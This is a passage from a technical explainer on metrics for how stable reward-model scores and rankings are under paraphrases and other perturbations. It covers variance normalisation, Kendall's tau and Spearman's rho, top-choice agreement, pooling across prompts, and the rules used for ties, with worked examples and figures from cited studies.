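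Multiplying all scores by 10 distorts variance differently. The scores 3, 2, 2 and 1 become 30, 20, 20 and 10, and their variance rises from 0.5 to 50, because variance grows with the square of the multiplier. No preference flips, but a Bradley-Terry probability of 73% becomes 99.995%.

The table shows how three changes to the scores affect each metric. The multiplier and the curve apply to every score under every wording. A strictly increasing curve, such as the sigmoid, keeps the scores in the same order.

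| Metric | Constant added to all responses to a prompt | All scores multiplied by *k* > 0 | All scores put through a strictly increasing curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Accuracy drop | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Margin shrinkage | Unchanged | Multiplied by *k*; unchanged as a share of the original margin | Generally changes |
| Score variance | Unchanged if every wording gets the same constant; otherwise it can change | Multiplied by *k*² | Generally changes |
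| Rank correlation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The three metrics that use only order are unchanged throughout. In practice, rounding can change their values in the last column, because a curve may squeeze two different scores so close together that the software stores them as equal, creating a tie.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, observe that the data often determine a learned reward model only up to a shift and a rescaling. They measure spread with the entropic risk premium, which is the mean score minus a kind of average that gives low scores extra weight. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the premium unchanged, but multiplying them by a constant changes it, because for small spreads it is roughly proportional to the variance. Like the variance, it therefore depends on the units of the scores.

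Zou and colleagues perturb the input to a reward model and use the spread in a response's scores as a proxy for disagreement among people, then favor responses with less spread. Under this interpretation, a high variance may mean that people disagree about the response rather than that the model is unreliable. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without several human ratings of the same response, so Zou and colleagues compare their proxy with human disagreement.

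### Putting scores on a common scale

Researchers have to put scores on a common scale before comparing variances across models. In an appendix on raw rewards, Wu and colleagues apply the sigmoid to every score that isn't already between 0 and 1, and they still find large changes. In the answer-format swap, scores fell sharply for correct mathematics solutions and rose for incorrect ones, which a shift shared by all scores can't explain.

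The sigmoid flattens out at both ends, so the same 2-point drop in raw score can have very different effects on its output. A drop from 8 to 6 lowers the output by 0.002 (from 0.9997 to 0.9975), while a drop from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.46 (from 0.73 to 0.27), more than 200 times as much. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so a developer could add 7 to all of a model's scores and turn the second case into the first without changing any preferences. Two models that always agree could therefore get very different stability results.

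The sigmoid can only shrink score changes, because its slope is never more than 1/4. A change of 0.46 after the sigmoid therefore requires a raw change of at least 1.84. The large changes that Wu and colleagues report for scalar models must reflect large raw changes, but a small change after the sigmoid could also come from a large raw change.

Another method divides the variance across rewordings by the variance of the model's scores over a whole dataset. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both variances by 100, so the ratio stays the same. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives a reliability, where 1 means that rewording has no effect. But the reliability depends on the dataset. Suppose rewording produces a variance of 0.5 in a model's scores on each of two datasets. If the first mixes excellent and terrible responses, its overall variance might be 10, which gives a reliability of 0.95.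 If the second contains responses of similar quality, its overall variance might be 1, which gives a reliability of 0.5.

Two models should therefore be compared on the same responses, and even then the choice of overall variance matters. If it includes differences between prompts, a model whose scores vary widely from prompt to prompt gets an inflated reliability, even though that variation does not help it rank responses to one prompt. The share of variance between prompts also differs across datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report a share of 26% for the human ratings in HelpSteer and near zero for those in its successor, HelpSteer2. For a model used only to rank, the variance among responses to the same prompt is a better denominator.

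The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for language model judges that grade from 1 to 10. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change the coefficient, but adding a constant does. The scores 3, 2, 2 and 1 have a coefficient of 0.35. Subtracting 1.9 from each keeps the standard deviation the same but lowers the mean to 0.1, which raises the coefficient to 7.1. Subtracting 2 makes the mean zero and the coefficient undefined. The metric is therefore unsuitable for most scalar models, whose scores can average close to zero. Grades from 1 to 10 avoid this problem because their mean is at least 1, but the coefficient still depends on where the scale starts, which is a convention. A judge with a mean grade of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a coefficient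 of 0.5, which doubles to 1 if the same scale is relabeled 0 to 9.

If scores have fixed limits, a researcher can compare the variance with the largest value it could take. Huawei Cloud's post-training team (2026), in *AgentOmnia*, do this for rewards between 0 and 1:

scoring consistency = 1 − 4 × (mean variance)

The factor of 4 is used because scores are limited to the range 0 to 1. A number in that range is never smaller than its square, so the average of the squared scores can't exceed the mean *m*. The variance is the average of the squares minus *m*², so it is at most *m* − *m*², which is largest, at 1/4, when *m* is 1/2. Multiplying the variance by 4 therefore gives a value between 0 and 1. The index is 1 when a response always receives the same score and 0 when half its scores are 0 and half are 1. With an odd number of scores, an even split is impossible, so the lowest value is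 slightly above 0 (0.11 for three scores).

*AgentOmnia* applies the formula to repeated scoring of identical inputs, so its index measures repeat noise, but the same calculation works for rewordings. A drawback is that nearly all realistic values are close to 1. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of one grade has a variance of 1, or 1/81 after rescaling to the range 0 to 1, and an index of 0.95. The index is this high even if most responses earn a 6, 7 or 8, which makes one grade a large part of the useful range. Scalar models have no fixed score limits to use for rescaling. Using the lowest and highest scores in a dataset instead lets one extreme response change the result for all the others.

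Another option is to standardise the scores of the responses to each prompt, as GRPO does, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and then measure how far the standardised scores move. *AgentOmnia* also compares standardised scores, but it compares a reward model's scores with the correct ones rather than comparing scores under two wordings. Standardising removes the effect of adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant. It also removes the absolute size of the differences between scores, which may matter. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 have the same standardised values as 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99, so a rewording that removed nearly all the difference between three responses would appear to change nothing.

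### Rewording variance and repeat variance

A generative judge's variance across rewordings may include repeat noise, the variation in its scores when it grades the same text again. Zheng and colleagues measured this noise separately. They wrote 60 travel plans, at three levels of quality, for groups of two, three, five or eight people with conflicting wishes. For each plan they made 55 versions that changed only the presentation, for instance by paraphrasing it, converting paragraphs to bullet points or discussing the travelers in another order. They also submitted each unchanged plan five times. Three language models graded every submission from 1 to 10 at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable next token and should in principle give repeatable output.

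Changing the presentation could change grades substantially. In one example, discussing the same three travelers in a different order raised Gemini-3-Flash's grade from 3.5 to 5.5, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's grades ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orders. The table shows variances averaged over the three judges for medium- and high-quality plans. The last two columns are calculated from the published values.

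| Travelers | Repeat variance | Rewording variance | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 2.6 |

A ratio above 1 indicates that presentation adds variation beyond repeat noise. But the ratio overstates the effect of presentation because each version was graded only once, and that grade also contains repeat noise. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, and the variance due to presentation is the difference between the columns. For eight travelers this is 0.68, or 1.6 times the repeat variance rather than 2.6 times.

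The difference and the ratio also lead to different conclusions about group size. As groups grow from two to eight travelers, the difference nearly doubles, which fits Zheng and colleagues' argument that judges become less consistent as they weigh more people's wishes. But repeat variance also nearly doubles, so the ratio barely changes.

The ratio can't be calculated for Gemini-3-Flash because its grades were identical on every repeat, making its repeat variance zero. Its rewording variance can be read directly, and for high-quality plans it rose from 0.64 with two travelers to 1.46 with eight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was at the other extreme, with a rewording variance of 1.32 and a repeat variance of 1.31 on medium-quality plans for eight travelers. Almost all of its variation under rewording could therefore be noise, even though the temperature was 0.

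For five travelers, the same judge's rewording variance on medium-quality plans was lower than its repeat variance, 1.46 against 1.77. Changing how a plan is presented can't remove noise, so this must be an estimation error. Each variance is estimated from five plans with five repeats each. If the repeats followed a normal distribution, the standard error of the repeat variance would be about a third of its value, so a ratio of 1.3 for one judge and one type of plan would be weak evidence of any effect.

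Variance was much lower for poor plans, at 0.25 across rewordings for eight travelers. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to grades clustering near the bottom of the scale, where they have little room to vary. But the average grades were about 2.5 to 3.2, which allows far more variance than 0.25. The variance may also be low because judges grade more consistently when a plan breaks its travelers' stated requirements.

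A ratio above 1 doesn't establish that the order of responses changes, because each plan's variance is calculated separately. In this setting, however, the errors are unlikely to cancel. A reworded prompt can shift all the responses together, but competing travel plans each have their own layout and order, so each can receive a different error. Zheng and colleagues work out what this does to GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above their group's average and discourages those below it. For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the average of a group of *G* responses, and for independent, normally distributed errors, the probability that training pushes in the right direction is:

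P(correct direction) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/*G*))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. In a group of eight, the probability is 98% if SNR is 4 and 86% if it is 1. With the error variance of 1.10 measured for eight travelers, an SNR of 1 means the candidates' true grades have a standard deviation of about one point. At that SNR, responses closer to the group average would be pushed the wrong way more than 14% of the time.

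## Rank correlation when there are several responses

Best-of-n selection and GRPO use a reward model to score several responses to one prompt. A rank correlation compares the order of those responses before and after a perturbation. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The two usual versions are Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of responses that keep or switch their order, and Spearman's rho, which measures the correlation between the two sets of ranks.

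### Computing tau and rho

Suppose a scalar reward model scores four responses under an original prompt and two paraphrases. Ranks are in brackets.

| Response | Original prompt | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4.1 (1) | 4.0 (1) | 3.0 (2) |
| X | 3.0 (2) | 2.8 (3) | 3.2 (1) |
| Y | 2.9 (3) | 2.9 (2) | 2.9 (3) |
| Z | 1.0 (4) | 1.1 (4) | 1.0 (4) |

Four responses form six pairs. Under the first paraphrase, X and Y trade places and the other five pairs keep their order. Tau is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered oppositely, divided by the number of pairs:

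tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

For rho, let *d* be the change in a response's rank and *n* the number of responses. X and Y each move one place, so the squared changes add up to 2:

rho = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Tau weights all flipped pairs equally, while rho in effect weights each flipped pair by how many places apart the two responses were originally, so rho falls further when a response makes a long move. If the order W, X, Y, Z becomes either W, Z, Y, X or X, Y, Z, W, three pairs flip and tau is 0. Rho is 0.2 for the first reordering but −0.2 for the second, because W drops from first to last.

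These formulas assume no ties. Researchers have modified tau to handle ties, though *Ties Matter* (2023) points out that the existing versions give no credit for predicting a tie correctly.

### When only the top response counts

Under the second paraphrase, W and X swap ranks. One pair flips and two ranks each change by one, so tau is again 0.67 and rho is again 0.8. But a developer who uses the model to pick the best of the four now gets X instead of W, whereas the first paraphrase did not change that choice.

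Swapping the top two responses lowers Kendall's tau less when the list is longer. Sixty-four responses form 2,016 pairs, so if only the top two trade places, tau is still 0.999 even though the selected response is different.

Top-choice agreement is the share of prompts for which the same response has the highest score before and after the perturbation. With *n* responses, random scores would give an agreement of 1/*n*, which is 25% for four responses and 1.6% for 64. With two responses, the agreement is 100% minus the flip rate.

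Top-choice agreement doesn't measure how much quality is lost when the choice changes. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Switching from the best candidate to any other loses at least 0.20, while switching from the second to the third loses 0.01. Landesberg's recovery rate accounts for the size of the loss by dividing the judge's improvement in quality over random choice by the improvement that perfect choices would achieve. A researcher with quality labels could report recovery before and after a perturbation alongside top-choice agreement.

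### Tau as a restated flip rate

Without ties, every pair either keeps its order or flips. If a share *F* of the pairs flips, then:

tau = (1 − *F*) − *F* = 1 − 2*F*

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives the same relation for comparisons between machine translation metrics and human judges, in the form tau = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1. On tie-free lists, tau therefore gives the same information as the flip rate over all pairs of responses to a prompt, but it is easier to misread. A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs kept their order, not 80%.

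*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports both tau and the share of reordered pairs for rankings of language models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries. The study replaced the judge rather than perturbing the input. Tau between the rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.87, and switching between Gemini and Claude Sonnet judges reordered roughly 18% to 29% of model pairs, with the 29% corresponding to the tau of 0.42. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which tests how rewards withstand errors in a judge's verdicts, reports an order flip rate over responses to the same prompt, so its results need no conversion from tau.

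When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with unchanged settings, the new versions ordered 15% to 19% of same-prompt pairs differently. Without ties, that is a tau of 0.62 to 0.70. A paraphrase that produces a tau of 0.65 has therefore changed the ranking about as much as retraining did in their experiment.

Fixed thresholds for tau are less helpful. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search systems, follows the information retrieval researcher Voorhees in treating two rankings as functionally equivalent if their tau is at least 0.9 and noticeably different if it is below 0.8. With four responses, tau can't fall between 0.67 and 1, so a single swap of near-equal responses already counts as a noticeable difference. An average tau of 0.9 over many such prompts means an average of 0.3 flipped pairs per prompt, so the order could have changed on as many as 30% of the prompts.

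If each prompt has a correct ranking, a researcher can also compute tau against it before and after the perturbation and report the drop. As with the accuracy drop, improvements offset new errors, so the drop in tau can be zero even though pairs have flipped.

*EST-PRM* (2026) uses the version with labels for process reward models, which score a chain of reasoning steps. It compares the Pearson correlation between scores and correctness before and after edits that don't affect correctness, such as added steps. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The paper treats score inflation separately, because an edit can raise the scores of correct and incorrect chains alike without weakening the correlation. An edit can also weaken the correlation without raising the average score, by shuffling scores within their existing range.

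### Why near-equal responses lower tau

X and Y differed by only 0.1 under the original prompt, but their swap lowered tau as much as any other single flip would. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) make this objection to tau in machine translation, where a metric can score lower for reversing two translations of nearly the same quality.

Like the flip rate, tau therefore depends on how close the responses are. Adding two terrible responses that always come last would increase the number of pairs from 6 to 15. Swapping X and Y would then lower tau to 0.87 instead of 0.67, even though the model would be no more consistent.

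*Rewarding DINO* (2026), which tests a robot reward model against known correct rewards, shows a similar effect. Tau differed greatly between recordings of expert behavior and recordings of random behavior, which the paper attributes to the small differences between rewards in the random recordings. The paper describes tau as comparing only consecutive moments, but its formula compares all pairs. Tau would usually be lower if computed only from consecutive moments, because their rewards tend to be the closest.

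DiIanni and Deutsch propose a measure that accounts for the size of each difference. They compute the difference in score between every two translations of the same text, then take the Pearson correlation between the metric's differences and the human ones. For a single list, this equals the ordinary Pearson correlation of the scores. On the four responses above, it gives 0.997 for the first paraphrase and 0.89 for the second, whereas tau and rho each give both paraphrases the same value.

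The Pearson values have weaknesses too. Both are high in large part because response Z scores far below the other three under every prompt. In tests with artificial noise, DiIanni and Deutsch found their measure less sensitive than a tau-based one to random noise, but more sensitive to a single extreme score. Unlike tau and rho, Pearson correlation also changes if a developer applies a sigmoid to the scores.

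### Averaging within prompts or pooling across them

With many prompts, a researcher can compute a correlation for each prompt and average the results, or pool all the responses into one list and compute a single correlation. Pooling adds comparisons between answers to different prompts, and these can outweigh the comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

For example, a reward model might score three responses to one prompt 10, 9 and 8, and three responses to another prompt 3, 2 and 1. Pooling the six responses gives 15 pairs, 6 within a prompt and 9 across prompts. The table shows two possible effects of a paraphrase.

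| Effect of the paraphrase | Average tau within prompts | Pooled tau |
|---|---|---|
| The order reverses within both prompts | −1 | 0.2 |
| The second prompt's scores all rise by 10 | 1 | −0.2 |

In the first row, the model reverses every preference that best-of-n selection would use, but the pooled tau is still positive. In the second row, the model keeps all of those preferences, but the pooled tau is negative. As the number of prompts grows, pairs within a prompt become a smaller share of the pooled pairs. With 100 prompts and four responses to each, they make up less than 1%.

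In results from a machine translation competition, DiIanni and Deutsch found that two deliberately uninformative metrics had pooled Pearson correlations of 0.26 and 0.25 with human scores. The first used only the source text and the second only a reference translation, so each gave the same score to every translation of a given text. The pooled correlations were positive because some texts are harder to translate than others. When the correlations were computed within each text and then averaged, both were 0.

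Landesberg found a smaller gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation for a working judge. GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and the pooled correlation with reference labels was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation to 0.27, and the average tau within prompts was 0.26. The judge picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, against 25% for random choice. These figures measure agreement with labels rather than consistency, but pooling affects the correlation between two sets of a model's own scores in the same way.

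A pooled correlation is appropriate when the developer compares responses to different prompts, for example to filter a dataset. Even then, it may mostly measure how stable the prompts' average scores are. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, where the human ratings show almost no such differences.

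### Requiring an identical order

Zhou and Li use a stricter metric in RMGAP. The reward model ranks the same four responses under a prompt and its two paraphrases. Exact-order consistency is the share of these groups of phrasings in which all three rankings are identical:

consistency = (groups with only one distinct ranking) / (all groups)

A group fails the exact-order test if even one pair is swapped under one phrasing. Suppose that in every group a model gives the same order under two phrasings and swaps two neighboring responses under the third. Its exact-order consistency is 0%, but its average tau is 0.78, because tau is 1 for one of the three comparisons between phrasings and 0.67 for the other two. If the swaps are always between the last two responses, top-choice agreement is 100%.

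The metric also depends heavily on the number of responses. Four responses have 24 possible orders. If a model ranked them at random under each of three phrasings, the second and third rankings would each match the first with probability 1/24, so all three would agree with probability (1/24)², or about 0.17%. In general, *n* responses have *n*! possible orders, so the chance level for *k* phrasings is (1/*n*!)^(*k*−1).

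| Responses | Possible orders | Chance level, two phrasings | Chance level, three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 0.17% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.83% | 0.007% |

A consistency of 25% is therefore no better than chance for two responses but about 144 times the chance level for four. Subtracting the chance level doesn't make the two comparable, because longer lists are also harder for models that don't guess. If each pair kept its order across all three phrasings with probability 95%, independently of the others, consistency would be 95% for two responses but only 74% for four, because all six pairs would have to keep their order. Real pairs aren't independent, but adding phrasings, or adding responses to a tie-free list, still can't raise consistency.

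On RMGAP, the highest consistency among the 24 configurations was 60.4%, and the two lowest were 0.21% and 0.60%. RMGAP has 4,388 groups of phrasings, so random ordering would produce about 8 matches. Zhou and Li's percentages for each subject area imply about 8 matches for the lowest configuration and 27 for the next. The lowest result looks like random ordering, while the next is low but above chance.

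### When the order should change

All these metrics treat a preserved order as the desired result, which is right for a paraphrase but not for every edit. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested edits that remove or replace information a judge needs. A language model wrote 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, and a process reward model ranked them with the input intact and again after each edit. One edit deleted the question, another deleted the first half of each solution, and a third attached the solutions to a different question.

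Deleting the question gave the highest Spearman correlation with the original ranking, whatever the number of solutions. A high correlation is good when the question is paraphrased, but here it suggests that the model hardly checks whether a solution answers the question. Some correlation is legitimate, because a solution often reveals the question and arithmetic mistakes are visible without it. But a model that relies only on the solution can't detect when a correct solution answers a different question.

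The correlation also rose with the number of solutions, which Xu and colleagues interpret as better consistency in larger sets. If they averaged rho over questions, part of the rise may come from the formula for rho. When a model's behavior stays the same and there are no ties, rho averages (3τ + (*n* − 2)ρ) / (*n* + 1) over lists of *n* independently sampled responses, where τ and ρ are tau and rho for a very long list. If those are 0.6 and 0.8, the average rho is 0.68 for 4 responses and 0.78 for 32. The average tau is 0.6 at either length, so tau is the safer choice for comparing lists of different sizes.

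Xu and colleagues also measured how often the selected solution was correct, averaged over four benchmarks. The first row of the table shows results with the same reward model as the correlation test. The second shows results with a weaker model writing the solutions and a reward model that scores whole solutions.

| Selection | No reward model | Question intact | Question deleted | Different question |
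|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, stronger writer | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Best of 8, weaker writer | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

The paper describes the effect of deleting the question as minor with both writers. However, selection added only 2.1 points with the stronger writer, so there was little to lose. With the weaker writer, selection added 10.4 points and deleting the question removed 3.0 of them, so the reward model made some use of the question in that test.

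For other edits, the ranking should reverse. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how reward models score single tokens (words or parts of words) as answers to prompts about the "best", "greatest" and "worst" thing. Tokens with more positive sentiment generally scored higher for "best" and "greatest" and lower for "worst". Changing "best" to "greatest" should give a tau near 1, while changing "best" to "worst" should give a strongly negative tau, although each edit replaces a single word.

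A test can include both prompt edits that should change the ranking and paraphrases that should not. In one RMGAP example, four responses define armed robbery in different styles. One prompt is for a precise definition for legal documents, and another is for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop. A good reward model should change its top choice between these prompts but keep its order across paraphrases of either one. A scalar model that ignored the prompt would have an exact-order consistency of 100%, but it would choose the same response for all four styles and be right 25% of the time.

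## How ties change the figures

A tie occurs when a reward model gives two responses the same score or judges neither to be better. For model B, the invented generative model that grades in whole numbers, changing only the rule for ties can move the accuracy drop from 0 to 11.9 points.

### Where ties come from

The most obvious cause of ties is coarse grading, such as a model scoring in whole numbers from 1 to 10, which allows only ten values. Ties can remain common even when decimals are allowed. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model with 32 billion parameters to critique a response and then score it from 0.0 to 10.0. The share of pairs with exactly equal scores (the tie rate) averaged 8.2% over five test sets and ranged from 5.0% to 11.3%. It would have been about 1% if the model had used all 101 one-decimal scores equally often and at random.

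Rewards that add up points from a checklist also produce ties. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* examines one such method, in which a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion and the response earns the points for the criteria it meets. Two responses that meet different criteria can earn the same total. On one science dataset, 60.2% of response pairs were tied.

Software can create a tie by rounding scores or by filling in a default. Zhou and Li's software, for example, enters a 5 when it can't read a grade. A pairwise judge may also have an option to call two responses equal, such as the C verdict in MT-Bench.

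Two responses can be equally good, as when "dolphin and shark" and "whale and octopus" both answer a request for two ocean animals. In the English–German competition data that *Ties Matter* analyses, expert translators gave equal scores to both translations of a sentence in 53% of pairs. In three quarters of those ties, they found no errors in either translation. Datasets that mark one response as chosen and the other as rejected have no label for ties, so a reward model's tie never matches the label, even if a careful reader would agree with it.

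### Accuracy under different rules

Before the paraphrases, model B gives the chosen response the higher grade in five pairs and the rejected one in one pair, and it ties the other four. Afterwards the counts are five, two and three. If *c* is the share of pairs ranked correctly and *t* is the tie rate, the usual rules give these results:

| Rule for ties | Accuracy | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
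| Count as wrong | *c* | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Half credit | *c* + *t*/2 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Exclude | *c* / (1 − *t*) | 83.3% | 71.4% | 11.9 points |

Three pairs change. Pair 3 goes from correct to tied, pair 6 from tied to correct, and pair 7 from tied to wrong. Counting ties as wrong misses the change in pair 7, because a tie and a wrong preference both score zero. Giving ties half credit captures all three changes. The resulting score also equals the accuracy the model would have on average if coin tosses broke every tie, which is the reason Song and colleagues give for using half credit.

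Excluding ties produces the largest drop, but the two accuracies are computed on different pairs, six before the paraphrases and seven after. Only five pairs are untied both times, and model B's accuracy on those is 80% both before and after. The whole 11.9-point drop therefore comes from the change in which pairs are counted. A researcher who wants to exclude ties can avoid this by keeping only the pairs that are untied both times and reporting how many remain.

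Evaluation code can introduce a fourth rule by accident. If it checks whether the chosen response's score is greater than *or equal to* the rejected one's, every tie counts as correct. Model B's accuracy then falls from 90% to 80%, and a model that gave every response the same score would have 100% accuracy.

The rule also affects comparisons between models. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to grade images from 0 to 10 against the text prompts that produced them. Their main results for image generation exclude ties, and an appendix gives half-credit results and tie rates. The last column below is the half-credit accuracy minus half the tie rate.

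| Test set and model | Tie rate | Ties excluded | Half credit | Ties wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-T2I, before training | 40.9% | 58.9% | 54.6% | about 34% |
| GenAI-T2I, after training | 12.2% | 71.2% | 68.4% | about 62% |
| MMRB2-T2I, before training | 56.6% | 59.4% | 53.5% | about 25% |
| MMRB2-T2I, after training | 20.7% | 67.9% | 63.9% | about 54% |

On GenAI-T2I, training improves accuracy by 12.3 points when ties are excluded, 13.8 when they get half credit and about 28 when they count as wrong. Bai and colleagues defend excluding ties because equal scores indicate no strict preference, so the figure measures how often the model's strict preferences are right. That is reasonable to measure, but it favors the untrained model, which ties more than half the pairs on MMRB2-T2I and is tested only on the rest.

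### Averaging several scores

Song and colleagues reduce ties by sampling several scores for each response and comparing the averages. The average tie rate falls from 8.2% with one sample to 2.3% with two and 0.47% with eight. Averaging also improves accuracy, and they name the high initial tie rate as a key reason, but resolving ties can't explain all of the improvement on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to small changes in content. The tie rate there was 5.1% with one sample. If each tie earns half credit, resolving every tie correctly would add about 2.6 points. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points, from 79.6% to 84.8%, so averaging must also have corrected some pairs the model had ranked wrongly.

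Averaging scores over several samples can make a reward model look less consistent in a perturbation test. Suppose two equally good responses both get a 7 under the original prompt and under a paraphrase, so the pair is tied each time. With averaging, they might get 7.1 and 6.9 under the original prompt but 6.9 and 7.1 under the paraphrase, which counts as a preference flip. The averaged scores are more precise, but they also show small random differences that the ties hid. A test should therefore average the same number of samples as the developer will in practice.

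### Flips into and out of a tie

The flip rate also needs a rule for ties. None of model B's pairs switches from a preference for one response to a preference for the other, so counting only full reversals gives a flip rate of 0%. Counting any changed verdict gives 30%, because pairs 3, 6 and 7 move into or out of a tie. Giving those changes half the weight of a full reversal gives 15%.

The half-weight rule matches half-credit accuracy. Pairs 3 and 7 each lose half a point and pair 6 gains half a point, which over ten pairs is a loss of 10% and a gain of 5%. The loss minus the gain is the accuracy drop of 5 points, and their sum is the flip rate of 15%, just as negative and positive flips combine when there are no ties. This relationship fails if the two metrics treat ties differently. For example, if accuracy counts ties as wrong but the flip rate counts only full reversals, a model that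 moves from correct preferences to ties on every pair has an accuracy drop of 100 points and a flip rate of 0%.

Any of these rates may differ from how often a user would see a different answer. If model B selects the response to show and software breaks each tie at random, the selection changes half the time on the three pairs that are tied once. It also changes half the time on pairs 5 and 9, which are tied both times, because the software chooses at random again each time. The expected rate is 2.5 changes in ten pairs, or 25%. If the software always picks the response listed first, the selection never changes on pairs 5 and 9.

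Reporting four shares avoids having to choose a single rule:

| What happens to the pair | Share of model B's pairs |
|---|---|
| Strict preference, same order both times | 50% |
| Tied both times | 20% |
| Tied once | 30% |
| Strict preference, order reversed | 0% |

A reader can calculate all three flip rates from this table. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* calls the first share the stable nonzero ordering share and reports it beside an order flip rate, which counts only full reversals. The stable share falls when a pair becomes tied or reverses order, so a model can't improve it by replacing preferences with ties.

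An experiment in the paper compared two ways of turning a judge's verdicts into a reward, using three independent sets of verdicts on the same responses. The first adds up the points for each criterion met. The second uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate a response's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts and the difficulty of each criterion. The table shows the results on the science dataset with many ties.

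| Reward | Tied pairs | Order preserved among untied pairs | Stable nonzero ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | 60.2% | 63.8% | 25.4% |
| Item response model | 46.8% | 65.2% | 34.7% |

The stable share is the untied share multiplied by the preservation rate. The two rewards are almost equally consistent among untied pairs, but over all pairs the item response model keeps a definite order 9.3 points more often, and about 8.5 of those points come from having fewer ties. Breaking more ties is useful only if the new preferences are meaningful. The preservation rate rose slightly, which suggests that the extra preferences were not just noise but does not show that they were correct.

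### Tau-a and tau-b

Suppose a model gives four responses the grades 8, 7, 7 and 5, and gives the same grades after a paraphrase. Nothing has changed, but one common version of Kendall's tau is below 1. That version, tau-a, is the formula for lists without ties, applied unchanged: *C* − *D* divided by the number of all pairs, where *C* counts the pairs with the same strict order both times and *D* those with opposite orders. Tau-b changes the denominator:

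tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √((pairs untied before) × (pairs untied after))

Five of the six pairs keep their order, and one is tied both times. Tau-a is 5/6, or 0.83, because the tied pair counts in the denominator but not in the numerator. Tau-b is 5 / √(5 × 5), or 1, because its denominator leaves out the tied pair.

If the grades instead become 8, 7, 6 and 5, the tie breaks. Tau-a is still 0.83, the same as when the tie is preserved, but tau-b falls to 0.91. If the model gives all four responses the same grade under either wording, tau-b is undefined because its denominator is zero.

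*Ties Matter* gives an example of how tau-b can still be misleading. The paper compares human scores with the scores of automatic translation metrics, but the calculation is the same for a reward model's scores before and after a paraphrase. Suppose six responses score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 before the paraphrase, so that six of the 15 pairs are tied. The table shows two possible sets of scores after it.

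| Scores afterwards | Pairs whose verdict changes | Tau-a | Tau-b | Pairs with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 1 of 15 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 93% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 of 15 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 60% |

In the first row, the model swaps the last two responses and keeps every tie. In the second, it keeps every strict preference but ranks the four responses that were tied. Tau-b is nearly the same for both rows, but tau-a is higher for the second because the numerator, *C* − *D*, does not count ties that appear in both sets of scores.

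Organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, have used other versions with the same weakness. Three of these versions ignore every pair with equal human scores, so a metric with the scores in the second row would get a perfect 1.0. One of the three also penalises a tie in the metric's scores as heavily as a reversed order. MaTESe, a metric that produces many ties, scored −0.459 under this version on the English–German data. Breaking its ties at random raised the score to about 0.15, even though random choices add no information about translation quality.

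Such versions are especially unsuitable for perturbation tests because they treat the two sets of scores differently. If the original scores replace the human ones, a paraphrase is penalized for creating a tie but not for breaking one, so swapping the two wordings would change the result.

### Prompts with no defined correlation

Researchers often drop a prompt from the average when its tau-b is undefined. Suppose a reward model keeps its ranking under a paraphrase for six prompts out of ten, but gives every response to the other four prompts a score of 7 after the paraphrase. Dropping the undefined values gives an average tau-b of 1, even though the paraphrase erased the ranking for 40% of the prompts. Counting them as zero gives 0.6, which better reflects the lost rankings. However, this would also penalise a model that gave all the responses to a prompt equal scores under both wordings,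 even though that model is consistent.

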